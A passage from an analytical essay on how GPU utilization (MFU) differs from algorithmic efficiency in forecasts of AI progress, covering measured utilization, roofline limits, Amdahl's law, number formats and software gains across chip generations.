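Better kernels lower the cost of running AI, so they should affect prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of that decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To account for competition, the paper restricts the data to open models, which any company can offer. It then divides by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the remaining decline, about a factor of 3 a year, to algorithmic efficiency.

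That factor of 3 probably includes utilization gains. A company that serves the same model with better kernels gets more tokens out of each chip and can charge less for them. If the hardware correction uses peak speeds, it doesn't remove this gain. A company with more customers can also process more requests together, which raises utilization even if the software stays the same.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known rates: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 3x a year from *The Price of Progress*. The last two correspond to halving times of about 6 and 7½ months. Because the rates are so similar, it is easy to assume that they measure the same thing, but Epoch AI's figure concerns training FLOP and the one from *The Price of Progress* concerns prices.

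Utilization also affects the trend in training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A count of the FLOP these runs performed includes gains from better use of chips. If utilization had doubled over five years, it would explain a little under a tenth of that growth.

### Separating chips, utilization and algorithms

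The way to avoid confusion is to give utilization a term of its own:

growth of effective compute = growth of chips + growth of u + growth of S

Here "chips" means the combined peak speed of all the chips in use, and S means only algorithms (including data), because u is now a separate term. The table shows which of the three terms each kind of evidence reflects.

| Data | Chips | u | S |
|---|---|---|---|
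| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | Yes | No | No |
| FLOP performed in the largest training runs | Yes | Yes | No |
| FLOP needed for a fixed score | No | No | Yes |
| Training time for a fixed score on the same chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Price of a fixed score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price of a fixed score, divided by the fall in peak hardware prices | No | Yes | Yes |

A forecaster can combine peak FLOP per dollar with the FLOP needed for a fixed score if they add a separate estimate of utilization, u. Adding that estimate to a trend based on prices would count utilization twice.

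### Leaving utilization out

A model without a term for utilization, u, implicitly holds it constant. This may not have mattered much so far. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a blog post by Gundlach, compared savings in FLOP with savings in running time. The two tracked each other well, and improvements that don't show up in FLOP counts looked relatively minor.

Utilization could still rise much faster than it has in the past. Human engineers had limited time, and tuning every kernel for every chip wasn't worth it, but AI systems could make this work easy. At 40% utilization, a forecast could leave out at most the remaining factor of 2.5, which is about ten months of progress at the average pace of Davidson's toy model.

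### Extrapolating past gains in utilization

The opposite error is to count past growth in u as part of S and assume that it will continue. This also biases the estimate of r, the returns to software research, because it includes a kind of gain that has to end.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at AI companies. These rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year in natural logarithms (0.92 means a factor of 2.5), which gives an r of 1.07. The 0.92 combines four estimates. The main one, 1.17, is the rate of decline in the compute needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on a science benchmark. Because this estimate is derived from the prices of open models, it probably includes some growth in utilization.

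To illustrate the split with assumed numbers, suppose the 0.92 included the full effect of utilization rising to 40% over five years.

| Assumed rise in utilization | Yearly growth from u | Yearly growth left for S | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 10% to 40% | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The growth rate of research staff doesn't need a correction here, because if a constant share of researchers works on kernels, the number who work on algorithms still grows at 0.86.

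A rise in utilization from 30% to 40% is enough to bring r down to 1, below which better software can't keep research accelerating without more chips or researchers. The true correction is probably smaller than in the table, since only one of the four estimates uses prices, and it is small compared with the other uncertainties. Tadepalli gives a 95% interval for r of 0.45 to 2.52, and finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the input that contributes most to the uncertainty about whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. But while random errors tend to shrink as researchers collect more data, this one would not, because a price-based estimate of r will be too high as long as utilization is rising.

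The effect on a simple extrapolation is less serious. If utilization doubled from 20% to 40% in five years and a forecaster extended the trend for another ten, they would implicitly assume 160% utilization, making their forecast too high by a factor of at least 1.6. But continuous growth at 0.92 a year multiplies efficiency by almost 10,000 over those ten years, so few people would notice the error.

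### Cases that change both terms

Some improvements change both the number of operations and how fast chips perform them. FlashAttention is the simplest example. In training, it reduces memory traffic by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, so the chip performs more operations. MFU and most estimates of training FLOP exclude these repeated operations. Under that convention, FlashAttention's direct gain counts entirely toward u. It may also have contributed to S indirectly, because it made training on long texts practical.

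Lower-precision training is harder to classify. Many AI chips do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers. This speedup counts as higher utilization if forecasters measure it against the 16-bit peak, and as better chips if they measure it against the 8-bit peak. Lower precision can also make training slightly less effective, so the model may need more FLOP to reach the same score. A study of algorithmic progress would then record a small drop in algorithmic efficiency, even though the developer finished training sooner.

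Sparse models can have the opposite problem. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's parameters, which reduces the FLOP per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the saving at about a factor of 2. But the remaining work is split into smaller, less even pieces, and the chips have to exchange more data, so utilization often falls. The next table compares the three techniques with a standard training run, using assumed numbers.

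| | FLOP needed | Useful FLOP/s | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FlashAttention | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8-bit training | 1.1 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In this example, the mixture-of-experts model makes training only 1.5 times as fast, although it counts as a twofold gain in the algorithmic trend. If engineers later write kernels that restore utilization to its old level, training time falls to half its original length. This looks like a new gain in u, but the algorithmic trend already included that saving.

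The split between u and S is therefore partly a matter of convention, and the two don't develop independently. Even among algorithms, gains don't always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found that combining the innovations they tested saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. For improvements like these, it is safer to measure how long the same chips take to reach a fixed score. This gives the combined gain in u and S, and MFU then shows how much came from better use of the chips.

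## Why utilization cannot exceed peak throughput

A chip can't do useful work faster than its peak throughput, so a developer using a fraction u of that peak can improve utilization by at most a factor of 1/u. Leading training runs already reach tens of percent of peak, and real programs don't sustain 100%, so the remaining gain is a small factor.

The table shows that factor, also in OOMs, for two utilization ceilings. The 100% ceiling follows from the definition of utilization, and the 70% ceiling is a rough estimate of what excellent software could sustain.

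| Utilization now | Gain up to 70% | Gain up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7× (0.85 OOM) | 10× (1 OOM) |
| 20% | 3.5× (0.54 OOM) | 5× (0.70 OOM) |
| 40% | 1.75× (0.24 OOM) | 2.5× (0.40 OOM) |
| 60% | 1.17× (0.07 OOM) | 1.67× (0.22 OOM) |

Raising utilization from 20% to 70% would be equivalent to about 13 months of progress at the average pace of Davidson's toy model, or about six months if utilization started at 40%.

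The arithmetic is hard to refute, but people disagree about how high utilization is now and how high it can go, and the bound depends on both. The calculation also assumes that the chip, the number format and the required computation stay fixed, and a change in any of these moves the bound.

### How close to peak a chip can run

A GPU's utilization should be highest when it only multiplies large matrices. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, tested this case at Nvidia. The H100's official 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s assumes that its matrix units run at 1,830 MHz. During a long series of multiplications, the chip's power and temperature controls held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz. At that speed, even a kernel that kept every matrix unit busy in every cycle would reach only 74% of peak. In a similar test on the newer GB200,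 utilization was about 55%.

Padding takes up a little more of the chip's throughput. Kernels cut matrices into tiles of fixed size and fill the incomplete ones with zeros, which the chip then multiplies like any other numbers. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, Pedersen and colleagues found that padding added 2–3% to the number of operations if the dimensions were multiples of 128, and about 5% if they weren't. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, it could add more than 50%.

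Supercomputers reach similar utilization. The Top500 list ranks them by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations, a task that is mostly matrix multiplication, and operators tune their machines carefully for the test. In the June 2025 list (reproduced in Dongarra, 2025), the machines ranked seventh to tenth reached between 71% and 82% of their peak throughput.

A utilization ceiling of 70% seems about right for the H100 and may be too high for newer chips. The last part of the gain is also harder to get because a kernel that keeps the arithmetic units busier makes the chip draw more power. If the chip is already at its power limit, its clock slows down, which offsets some of the improvement.

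### What a training run loses

Matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the FLOP in a typical transformer layer, according to Pedersen and colleagues. The remaining 0.2% consists of operations such as activation functions, which do little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. If these operations ran at a five-hundredth of peak speed, they would take as long as all the matrix multiplications together, and utilization couldn't exceed 50%. This is why engineers work so hard to optimize them despite their small share of the FLOP.

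Chips also have to wait for one another. In a large run, different groups of chips process different text and then combine their results before starting the next step. Good code does most of this communication while the chips are still computing, but they usually still have to wait for some of it. Mistakes can make the wait much longer. In one of Nvidia's robotics labs, someone had left a debugging option switched on, so 256 H100s were checking every exchange of data through much slower processors. Utilization rose by a factor of 2.5 once the team removed the option.

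If a model is too big for one group of chips, the developer can split its layers among several groups and pass the data from one to the next, as on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do at the start of each step, and the first group has nothing to do in the middle, while it waits for results to come back. With p groups and m small batches of data per step, the idle share is:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

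With eight groups, the idle share is 18% with 32 batches and 5% with 128. But cutting the same data into more batches makes the matrices smaller and less efficient to process, and adding more data to each step eventually does little for the model's learning.

Failures matter because there are so many chips. If each chip fails once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four and a half hours. If each failure wastes 20 minutes through lost work and restarting, the run loses nearly 8% of its time.

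These losses combine multiplicatively. In the next table, the clock figure comes from the H100 test, the padding figure is consistent with that test, and the other figures are assumptions for a well-run training job.

| Source of loss | Share that remains | Utilization so far |
|---|---|---|
| Slower clock under load | 74% | 74% |
| Padding | 97% | 72% |
| Operations other than matrix multiplication | 85% | 61% |
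| Idle time in the pipeline | 95% | 58% |
| Waiting for communication | 90% | 52% |
| Failures and restarts | 95% | 50% |

Each loss after the first looks modest, but together the losses bring the job's utilization down to 50%, the top of the 35–50% range that Pedersen and colleagues describe as healthy. If engineers halved every loss except the clock's, which would take five separate improvements, utilization would rise to about 61%, a gain of 1.2 times.

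### The roofline and text generation

Utilization is much lower when a model writes text for users, and the roofline model explains why. It gives an upper limit on the speed of any kernel:

highest FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

On a graph of speed against FLOP per byte, the limit slopes upwards and then flattens at the chip's peak, like a roof. For an H100, which can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, it flattens at about 300 FLOP per byte. Kernels below that ratio are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

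A language model normally writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read every parameter the model uses. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, and the chip does two FLOP with it, one multiplication and one addition. That is one FLOP per byte. The H100 can read at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so even with a perfect kernel it can do at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s for a single user, or about 0.3% of its peak.

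Batching helps because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for many users. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters, or 60 gigabytes, runs on one H100. Ignoring everything except the parameters, the roofline gives these limits:

| Users served together | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 ms | 56 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18 ms | 56 | 3% |
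| 100 | 18 ms | 56 | 34% |
| 300 | 18 ms | 55 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 61 ms | 16 | 100% |

Up to about 300 users, adding someone to a batch doesn't seem to slow the others down. Beyond that, the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity, and each additional user slows down all the others. Requests also arrive at different times, so a company may have to delay some of them to fill a batch.

In practice, memory limits the chip well before it reaches peak throughput. For each conversation, the chip stores intermediate results for all the text so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads them for every new token. Users generally can't share these caches the way they share the model's parameters. This model takes up 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving 20 for caches. If each conversation needs one gigabyte, only 20 users fit. Reading all 80 gigabytes for each round of tokens takes 24 ms,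 so the chip reaches only about 5% of peak throughput even though its memory bandwidth is fully used.

The roofline is still optimistic, because it ignores latency, the delay before memory starts to deliver data. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, memory bandwidth grows two- or threefold with each generation of GPUs, but latency hasn't improved. Such delays dominate once a system has to produce each token in less than a millisecond.

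A model can process all the words of a user's prompt at once, so it uses each parameter many times and the chip can come much closer to its peak than when the model writes an answer. Overall utilization in serving therefore depends on how long the prompts are compared with the answers, as well as on the software.

### Measured utilization in training

Google's 2022 PaLM paper popularised MFU and reported 46%. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 paper reported 38–43% for the largest model, depending on the number of chips and the sequence length. Both companies used 16-bit arithmetic, and both chose to publish figures from carefully tuned runs.

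Utilization is lower in more ordinary work. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 jobs that one of Nvidia's research groups ran on H100s over two weeks. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs reached 35%, while those on 5,888 GPUs reached only 14%. In a broader review of Nvidia's own clusters, training MFU averaged about 20%, although only a fifth of the workloads reported it. These figures are more believable because Nvidia sells the chips and has little reason to exaggerate how badly its own staff use them.

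xAI has the lowest published figure for a big developer. *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, a spring 2026 article in the technology news site The Information, reported that the company's MFU had recently been about 11% across around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called 11% appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%.

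At the high end, *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques*, from the GPU rental company Lambda, claims utilization of more than 60% for versions of Llama 3.1 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, against an industry norm of 35–45%. These were benchmarks, so failures and other disruptions of a months-long run probably had little effect. Lambda's summary also doesn't specify the number format. If the company used 8-bit arithmetic but divided by the 16-bit peak, the result would be far less impressive.

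| Training | Chips | Format of the peak | Date | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | TPU v4 | 16-bit | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) | H100 | 16-bit | 2024 | 38–43% |
| 608 Nvidia research jobs | H100 | 16-bit | Aug–Sep 2025 | 25% |
| xAI's GPUs | Various Nvidia | Not stated | Spring 2026 | 11% |
| Lambda's Llama 3.1 benchmarks | Blackwell | Not stated | Undated | Over 60% |

The figures for xAI and PaLM don't measure quite the same thing. PaLM's covers a single training run in progress. A figure for a whole cluster can also include idle hours, and The Information points out that training is "bursty", with quiet periods while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. If xAI's chips were busy 30% of the time and reached 37% utilization while busy, the overall figure would be 11%. Better kernels would raise only the 37%. Better scheduling could raise the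 30%, but some idle time would remain because researchers need time to think between runs.

MFU figures can also be wrong, because someone has to work out how many FLOP the model requires. One Nvidia job on 288 GPUs reported 54%, making it appear to be one of the best in the fleet, but Pedersen and colleagues found that counters built into the chips showed only 26%. The training software did not account for a step that shrinks the data before most of the computation, so it counted about three times too many FLOP. The corrected MFU was 18%. Such mistakes are most likely with unusual model designs, which new models often have.

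This evidence supports assuming that utilization starts at 35–45% for a well-run training job and perhaps 10–25% for an average one. With a ceiling of 70%, well-run jobs could improve by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, and average ones by a factor of about 3 to 7.

### Fu and Dettmers

The best-known dispute about this headroom is between Dan Fu and Tim Dettmers, two researchers who have worked on making AI run efficiently. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that AI is close to the physical limits of computation. A week later, Together AI published a summary of Fu's reply, "Yes, AGI Can Happen". The summary refers to its target only as "some recent analysis", but the title makes the target fairly obvious, and both men discussed the two essays as opposing views on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026).

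Dettmers bases his case on the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help memory much less because data still has to travel across the chip. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip with enormous peak throughput, but that memory couldn't supply it with data fast enough. In his view, GPUs stopped getting much better for their price around 2018 and have since relied on one-off improvements such as lower precision. He considers efficient serving at large scale a mostly solved engineering problem, and expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

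Fu replies that developers are far from fully using the chips they have. He is the source of Together AI's figures of about 20% MFU for training, with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 as examples, and single digits for inference. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to provide the next order of magnitude in performance.

His figure for training is sound, but it depends on which peak is used. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's announcement that it trained the largest Llama 4 model in 8-bit arithmetic at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. If those GPUs were H100s, this is 20% of their 8-bit peak and 39% of their 16-bit peak. Llama 3 had reached about 40% of the 16-bit peak, so each chip did roughly as much useful work as before. Utilization appears to have halved mainly because it was measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice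 as high.

The 20% still reflects real unused capacity, since Meta was getting only a fifth of what the chips' 8-bit units could do. But the comparison suggests that something other than arithmetic was limiting the run. Pedersen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a run on 6,144 GB200s. When the team switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic to 16-bit only, useful FLOP/s stayed about the same and MFU went up.

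Fu's figure for inference is plausible too, but it is weaker evidence of headroom than he implies. In the roofline example, a chip at 5% of its arithmetic peak was already using 100% of its memory bandwidth. Better kernels could not speed it up without changing the model, the number format or the number of users. For generating text, SemiAnalysis considers memory bandwidth utilization a less misleading measure than MFU. A forecaster who read 5% MFU as a possible twentyfold gain would mostly be counting arithmetic that the chip's memory bandwidth can't support.

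Dettmers is right about that limit, but he gives no utilization figures, and the measurements don't fit well with his claim that little is left to gain. A debugging option that wastes more than half of 256 GPUs suggests that the industry is not at the physical limit. His claim about efficient serving applies best to the largest companies, which have enough users to fill big batches and enough chips to spread a model across them and leave room for caches. He accepts that smaller operators are much less efficient and thinks better software could fix this.

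Both men have a stake in the question. Fu runs the kernel team at Together AI, which sells AI computing. Dettmers works at the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models on modest budgets and would look better placed if enormous clusters were no longer worth the investment. Dettmers's stake is weaker than Fu's, and neither is a reason to ignore their arguments.

The numerical gap between the two papers is smaller than their titles suggest. Raising utilization from 20% to a ceiling of 70% would give a factor of 3.5, and perfect software would give a factor of 5. The rest of Fu's order of magnitude would have to come from elsewhere, such as the 4-bit training and newer chips on his list.

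### Why faster kernels don't make training equally fast

Individual kernels can still improve a lot, which makes it tempting to apply their gains to the whole training run. The computer designer Gene Amdahl explained in 1967 why this doesn't work. If one part of a program takes up a share p of the running time, and someone makes that part s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

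If a kernel takes up 20% of a run's time, making it twice as fast speeds up the run by only 11%. Even if the kernel took no time, the gain would be 25%.

Nvidia's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels*, which concerns mixture-of-experts models, is a good recent example. Usually, one kernel multiplies two matrices and writes the result to main memory, another reads it back and applies the activation function, and a third may convert the numbers to a shorter format. Nvidia combined these steps into one kernel, so the intermediate results never leave the chip. The activation function combines two parts of the matrix that different groups of arithmetic units would normally compute, so Nvidia had to reorder the model's parameters to have the same group compute both.

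The combined kernels ran 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the separate ones. In Nvidia's internal tests, training became up to 8% faster for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 93% faster for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model.

The 8% gain fits Amdahl's law. If the new kernels were twice as fast, the old ones took up about 15% of the running time, and if they were 1.3 times as fast, about 32%. But the same calculation does not work for GPT-OSS. For training to become 93% faster, the old kernels would have had to take up 96% of the running time if the new ones were twice as fast, and even 100% would not be enough if they were 1.3 times as fast.

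The new kernels also reduce the time the GPU spends waiting for the CPU, which Nvidia says accounts for part of the larger gain. The number of tokens each expert, or sub-network, will receive isn't known in advance, so the GPU used to send these counts to the CPU and wait for it to launch the right amount of work. The new kernels keep the counts in GPU memory, so the CPU can schedule a whole training step at once. They can also leave some arithmetic units free for communication during computation. For GPT-OSS, most of the benefit probably came from removing the waits for the CPU.

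Amdahl's law therefore applies to the part that someone speeds up, and a new kernel may speed up more than its own share of the work. The 93% speedup is still compatible with the ceiling on utilization. If the required FLOP and peak throughput stayed the same, the run must have started below 52% utilization. Both results are "up to" figures from a company that wants its chips to look good, so a typical user should expect less.

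The law also means that a kernel's rate of improvement cannot be extrapolated to the whole run. Suppose a kernel takes up half of the running time and its speed doubles every year. The whole run speeds up by a factor of 1.33 in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.11 in the third. Engineers would then move on to another part, but overall speed would still approach the ceiling in smaller and smaller steps.

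### A 50,000-fold speed-up that ends below half of peak

Software can still bring enormous gains when the starting point is bad enough. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that computers would have to get faster mainly through better software, algorithms and hardware design, because transistors could not get much smaller. Tao Schardl, a coauthor of that paper, demonstrates the case for software in *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (2024) by multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on a server with 18 processor cores. The textbook method takes about 137 billion FLOP, and his first version, written in Python, runs for almost six hours.

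| Version | Running time | Total speed-up | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | 1× | 0.001% |
| C | 1,156 s | 18× | 0.01% |
| Better loop order and compiler settings | 55 s | 385× | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.0 s | 6,921× | 5% |
| More reuse of data close to the cores | 1.3 s | 16,197× | 13% |
| Instructions that process several numbers at once | 0.39 s | 53,292× | 42% |

Changing only the order of the loops made the C program 6.5 times as fast. The program did the same multiplications and additions, but it went through the matrices in the order they are stored in memory, so the processor found the numbers it needed in its cache much more often.

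After these optimizations, the program ran at only 42% of peak throughput, and Intel's professional library reached 40%. Perfect code could therefore run at most 2.4 times faster. The speed-up was so large because the Python version had used less than a thousandth of one percent of the machine's peak throughput.

AI software sometimes starts almost as badly, though usually only for a few weeks. SemiAnalysis tracked the speed of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X chip after the model's release. At first each chip produced about 20 tokens a second. Twenty-six days and 31 sets of code changes later, it produced 2,256, a gain of 110 times, and individual users also got answers faster. If the operations per token and the chip's peak stayed the same, the first version must have run below 1% of peak. Some of the gain came from storing the parameters in 4 bits, which reduces memory traffic and can raise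 the peak itself, so the first version may have run at a somewhat higher percentage of its peak.

Nobody would train a leading model with code that inefficient, because developers would see the cost in the first month and fix it. The best-tuned training runs reach around 40% of peak throughput, about the same as the final version of Schardl's program. Larger gains are available in newly released models, unfamiliar chips and the many smaller jobs that nobody has had time to tune.

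## Why the bound moves with new chips, number formats and algorithms

The ceiling on utilization holds for one chip, one number format and one algorithm, and AI developers keep replacing all three. Critics of the bounded view have a good argument that engineers can make similar gains again with every new chip, because each one brings a higher peak and badly tuned software. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes AI performance in roughly these terms, with new hardware bringing a jump every year and software adding continuous gains on top. If those gains accumulated, kernel work would be a lasting source of growth.

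### Gains on chips already in service

In VentureBeat's *MLPerf 4.0 training results show up to 80% in AI performance gains* (2024), David Salvator of Nvidia said that software typically makes a chip 2 to 2.5 times as fast over its product life. MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks that measure how long systems take to train standard models. On these tests, Nvidia made its V100 up to twice as fast as at launch in less than two years, and had made its A100 2.5 times as fast by late 2022.

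The H100 gained less on MLPerf, where Nvidia made 512 H100s 27% faster at training a model the size of GPT-3 in the year to June 2024. Engineers got a 4% speedup by moving some of each chip's power from its cache to its arithmetic units, which raised the clock speed. Nvidia's *Peak Training* puts the total speedup at 1.3 times later that year, so there was little further progress on this test.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) found a larger gain for a model of the same size on 128 H100s. During 2024, MFU rose from 34% to 54% in 16-bit arithmetic and from 29.5% to 39.5% in 8-bit. Nvidia's engineers had written better kernels and reduced the number of arithmetic units used for communication between GPUs. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, barely sped up between November 2024 and April 2025, which suggests that most of the easy gains were gone by then.

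The climb started again on Blackwell, the next generation. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet done a very large training run on Blackwell's GB200 system, because its software was immature and its hardware unreliable. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that the later GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,088 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in November 2025 and 1,648 in June 2026. Serving improved too. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that the B200's throughput doubled at some response speeds within about four months. Over the same period, the older H200 didn't improve at all in one configuration, because it was already close to its theoretical peak for that work.

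| Chip | Work | Period | Gain from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | MLPerf training | Under two years, to 2020 | Up to 2× |
| A100 | MLPerf training | 2020 to late 2022 | 2.5× |
| H100 | GPT-3, 512 GPUs | June 2023 to June 2024 | 1.27× |
| H100 | GPT-3, 128 GPUs, 16-bit | January to December 2024 | 1.6× |
| H100 | GPT-3, 128 GPUs, 8-bit | January to December 2024 | 1.3× |
| GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 training | November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.5× |
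| B200 | Serving DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2× |
| H200 | Serving DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | None |

Most of the training figures come from Nvidia or from its benchmark scripts, and the "up to" figures are best cases. The size of a gain also depends heavily on the starting speed. Nvidia reports that over six months, DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB300 became 1.5 times as fast with its own Megatron Core software and nearly 10 times as fast with JAX, a rival framework. Most of the JAX gain was catching up, since JAX still reached only 1,025 trillion FLOP/s, less than Megatron Core had reached in November.

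A new model can also start another round of software gains on an old chip. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, recorded a performance gain of about 1.7 times on the B200 in the six weeks after DeepSeek released V4. Nvidia's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel written for layers 4,096 numbers wide, but V4-Pro's layers are 7,168 wide. For over a week, the model ran with the default settings without crashing immediately but produced invalid text.

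### Why repeated gains may not add up

Engineers can keep making these gains because much of what they achieve on one chip doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose they raise chip A's utilization from 25% to 50% in two years. Chip B then arrives with three times the peak performance, but its software is immature, so utilization is back at 25%.

| Year | Chip | Peak | Utilization | Useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
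| 0 | A, new | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| 2 | A, mature | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | B, new | 300 | 25% | 75 |
| 4 | B, mature | 300 | 50% | 150 |

Useful speed rises sixfold, from 25 to 150, because the peak triples and utilization doubles overall. Engineers double utilization twice, but the switch to chip B halves it in between. A third generation with three times the peak would bring another factor of 3, while utilization would still contribute a single factor of 2, however many generations followed. Spread over four years, that factor of 2 is a gain of 19% a year, but over twenty years it is only 3.5% a year.

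Nvidia's first H100 results allow a rough check of the example. According to Nvidia, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been when it first entered MLPerf. The H100's 8-bit peak is 6.3 times the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so when both chips were new, their speeds differed by about as much as their peaks, as the example predicts. The close match may be partly luck, because 6.7 is a best case. The A100 had become 2.5 times as fast since its first results, so the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as the A100 was by then.

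Developers rarely publish average utilization, so it is hard to test whether it fluctuates around a constant. The best-known figures, for PaLM in 2022 and Llama 3 in 2024, show no upward trend.

Average utilization could still rise if AI systems tuned the software before each chip shipped. In the example, utilization would be 50% from the first day instead of averaging about 38% over the chip's life, a one-time gain of 1.3 times. The argument is also weaker for a short takeoff. If the whole takeoff fits within one chip generation, utilization does not reset, and a climb from 25% to 50% gives the full factor of 2.

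### Fewer bits per number

Shorter numbers raise the peak itself. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers is smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, so more fit on a chip. The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit peak. Blackwell chips added 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB200 does at four times its 16-bit peak. Shorter numbers also need less memory traffic.

As with Llama 4, the apparent room for improvement depends on the number format. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's copy of preliminary specifications, implies peaks per GPU of about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, 5,000 trillion for 8-bit and 15,300 trillion for 4-bit. The next table compares the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 with each peak.

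| Format of the peak | November 2025 | June 2026 | Gain left to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 44% | 66% | 1.5× |
| 8-bit | 22% | 33% | 3.0× |
| 4-bit | 7% | 11% | 9.3× |

The last row would apply only if the whole model could train in 4 bits, which would probably ruin its accuracy. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible patterns. In a common format, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover larger values, a small group of numbers shares a scaling factor. If the largest number in a group is 60, the factor is 10, and the chip can store only 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60, so it rounds a 2 in the same group to 0.

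Training makes this worse because it changes parameters in tiny steps. Adding 0.1 to a stored 20 leaves it at 20, so the model learns nothing from that step. Developers therefore keep a higher-precision copy of the parameters for updates and use more bits in the parts of the model where errors do the most damage.

Engineers gradually find ways to use fewer bits in more places. In its June 2026 MLPerf entry for DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia moved attention from 16 bits to 8 and reported no loss of quality. Some of the GB300's gain therefore came from changing the number format on the same chip.

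By Amdahl's law, switching only part of a run to a faster number format speeds up the whole run by much less than it speeds up that part. If half of a run becomes four times as fast, the whole run is only 1.6 times as fast. The scaling factors also take time to process. Pedersen and colleagues found that 4-bit multiplication of large matrices on a GB200 was about 3.4 times as fast as 16-bit, not four times. Nvidia found that whole training runs on the same GB200 system were up to 1.4 times as fast with 4-bit arithmetic as with 8-bit, although the system's peak speed is twice as high in 4-bit.

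This sequence has to end soon. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubled the peak again, the remaining gain would be a factor of 4, not counting any loss of accuracy.

Past growth in peak throughput came partly from halving the length of numbers twice, from 16 bits to 4. The V100's 16-bit peak was 125 trillion FLOP/s, and the GB200's 4-bit peak is about 10,000 trillion, an 80-fold increase. Better chips account for a factor of 20 and shorter numbers for the remaining factor of 4. A forecaster who extends the 80-fold trend assumes that number formats can keep shrinking at the same rate.

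Software can't bring all of this gain to old chips either. An H100 can store a model's parameters in 4 bits, which saves memory, but it has no 4-bit arithmetic units, so it has to convert the numbers before multiplying them.

### How FlashAttention avoids memory traffic

A better algorithm can raise utilization without changing the chip, the number format or the result. FlashAttention does this for attention. To compute attention for a token, the model calculates a score for every token it can refer to, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average a set of vectors called values.

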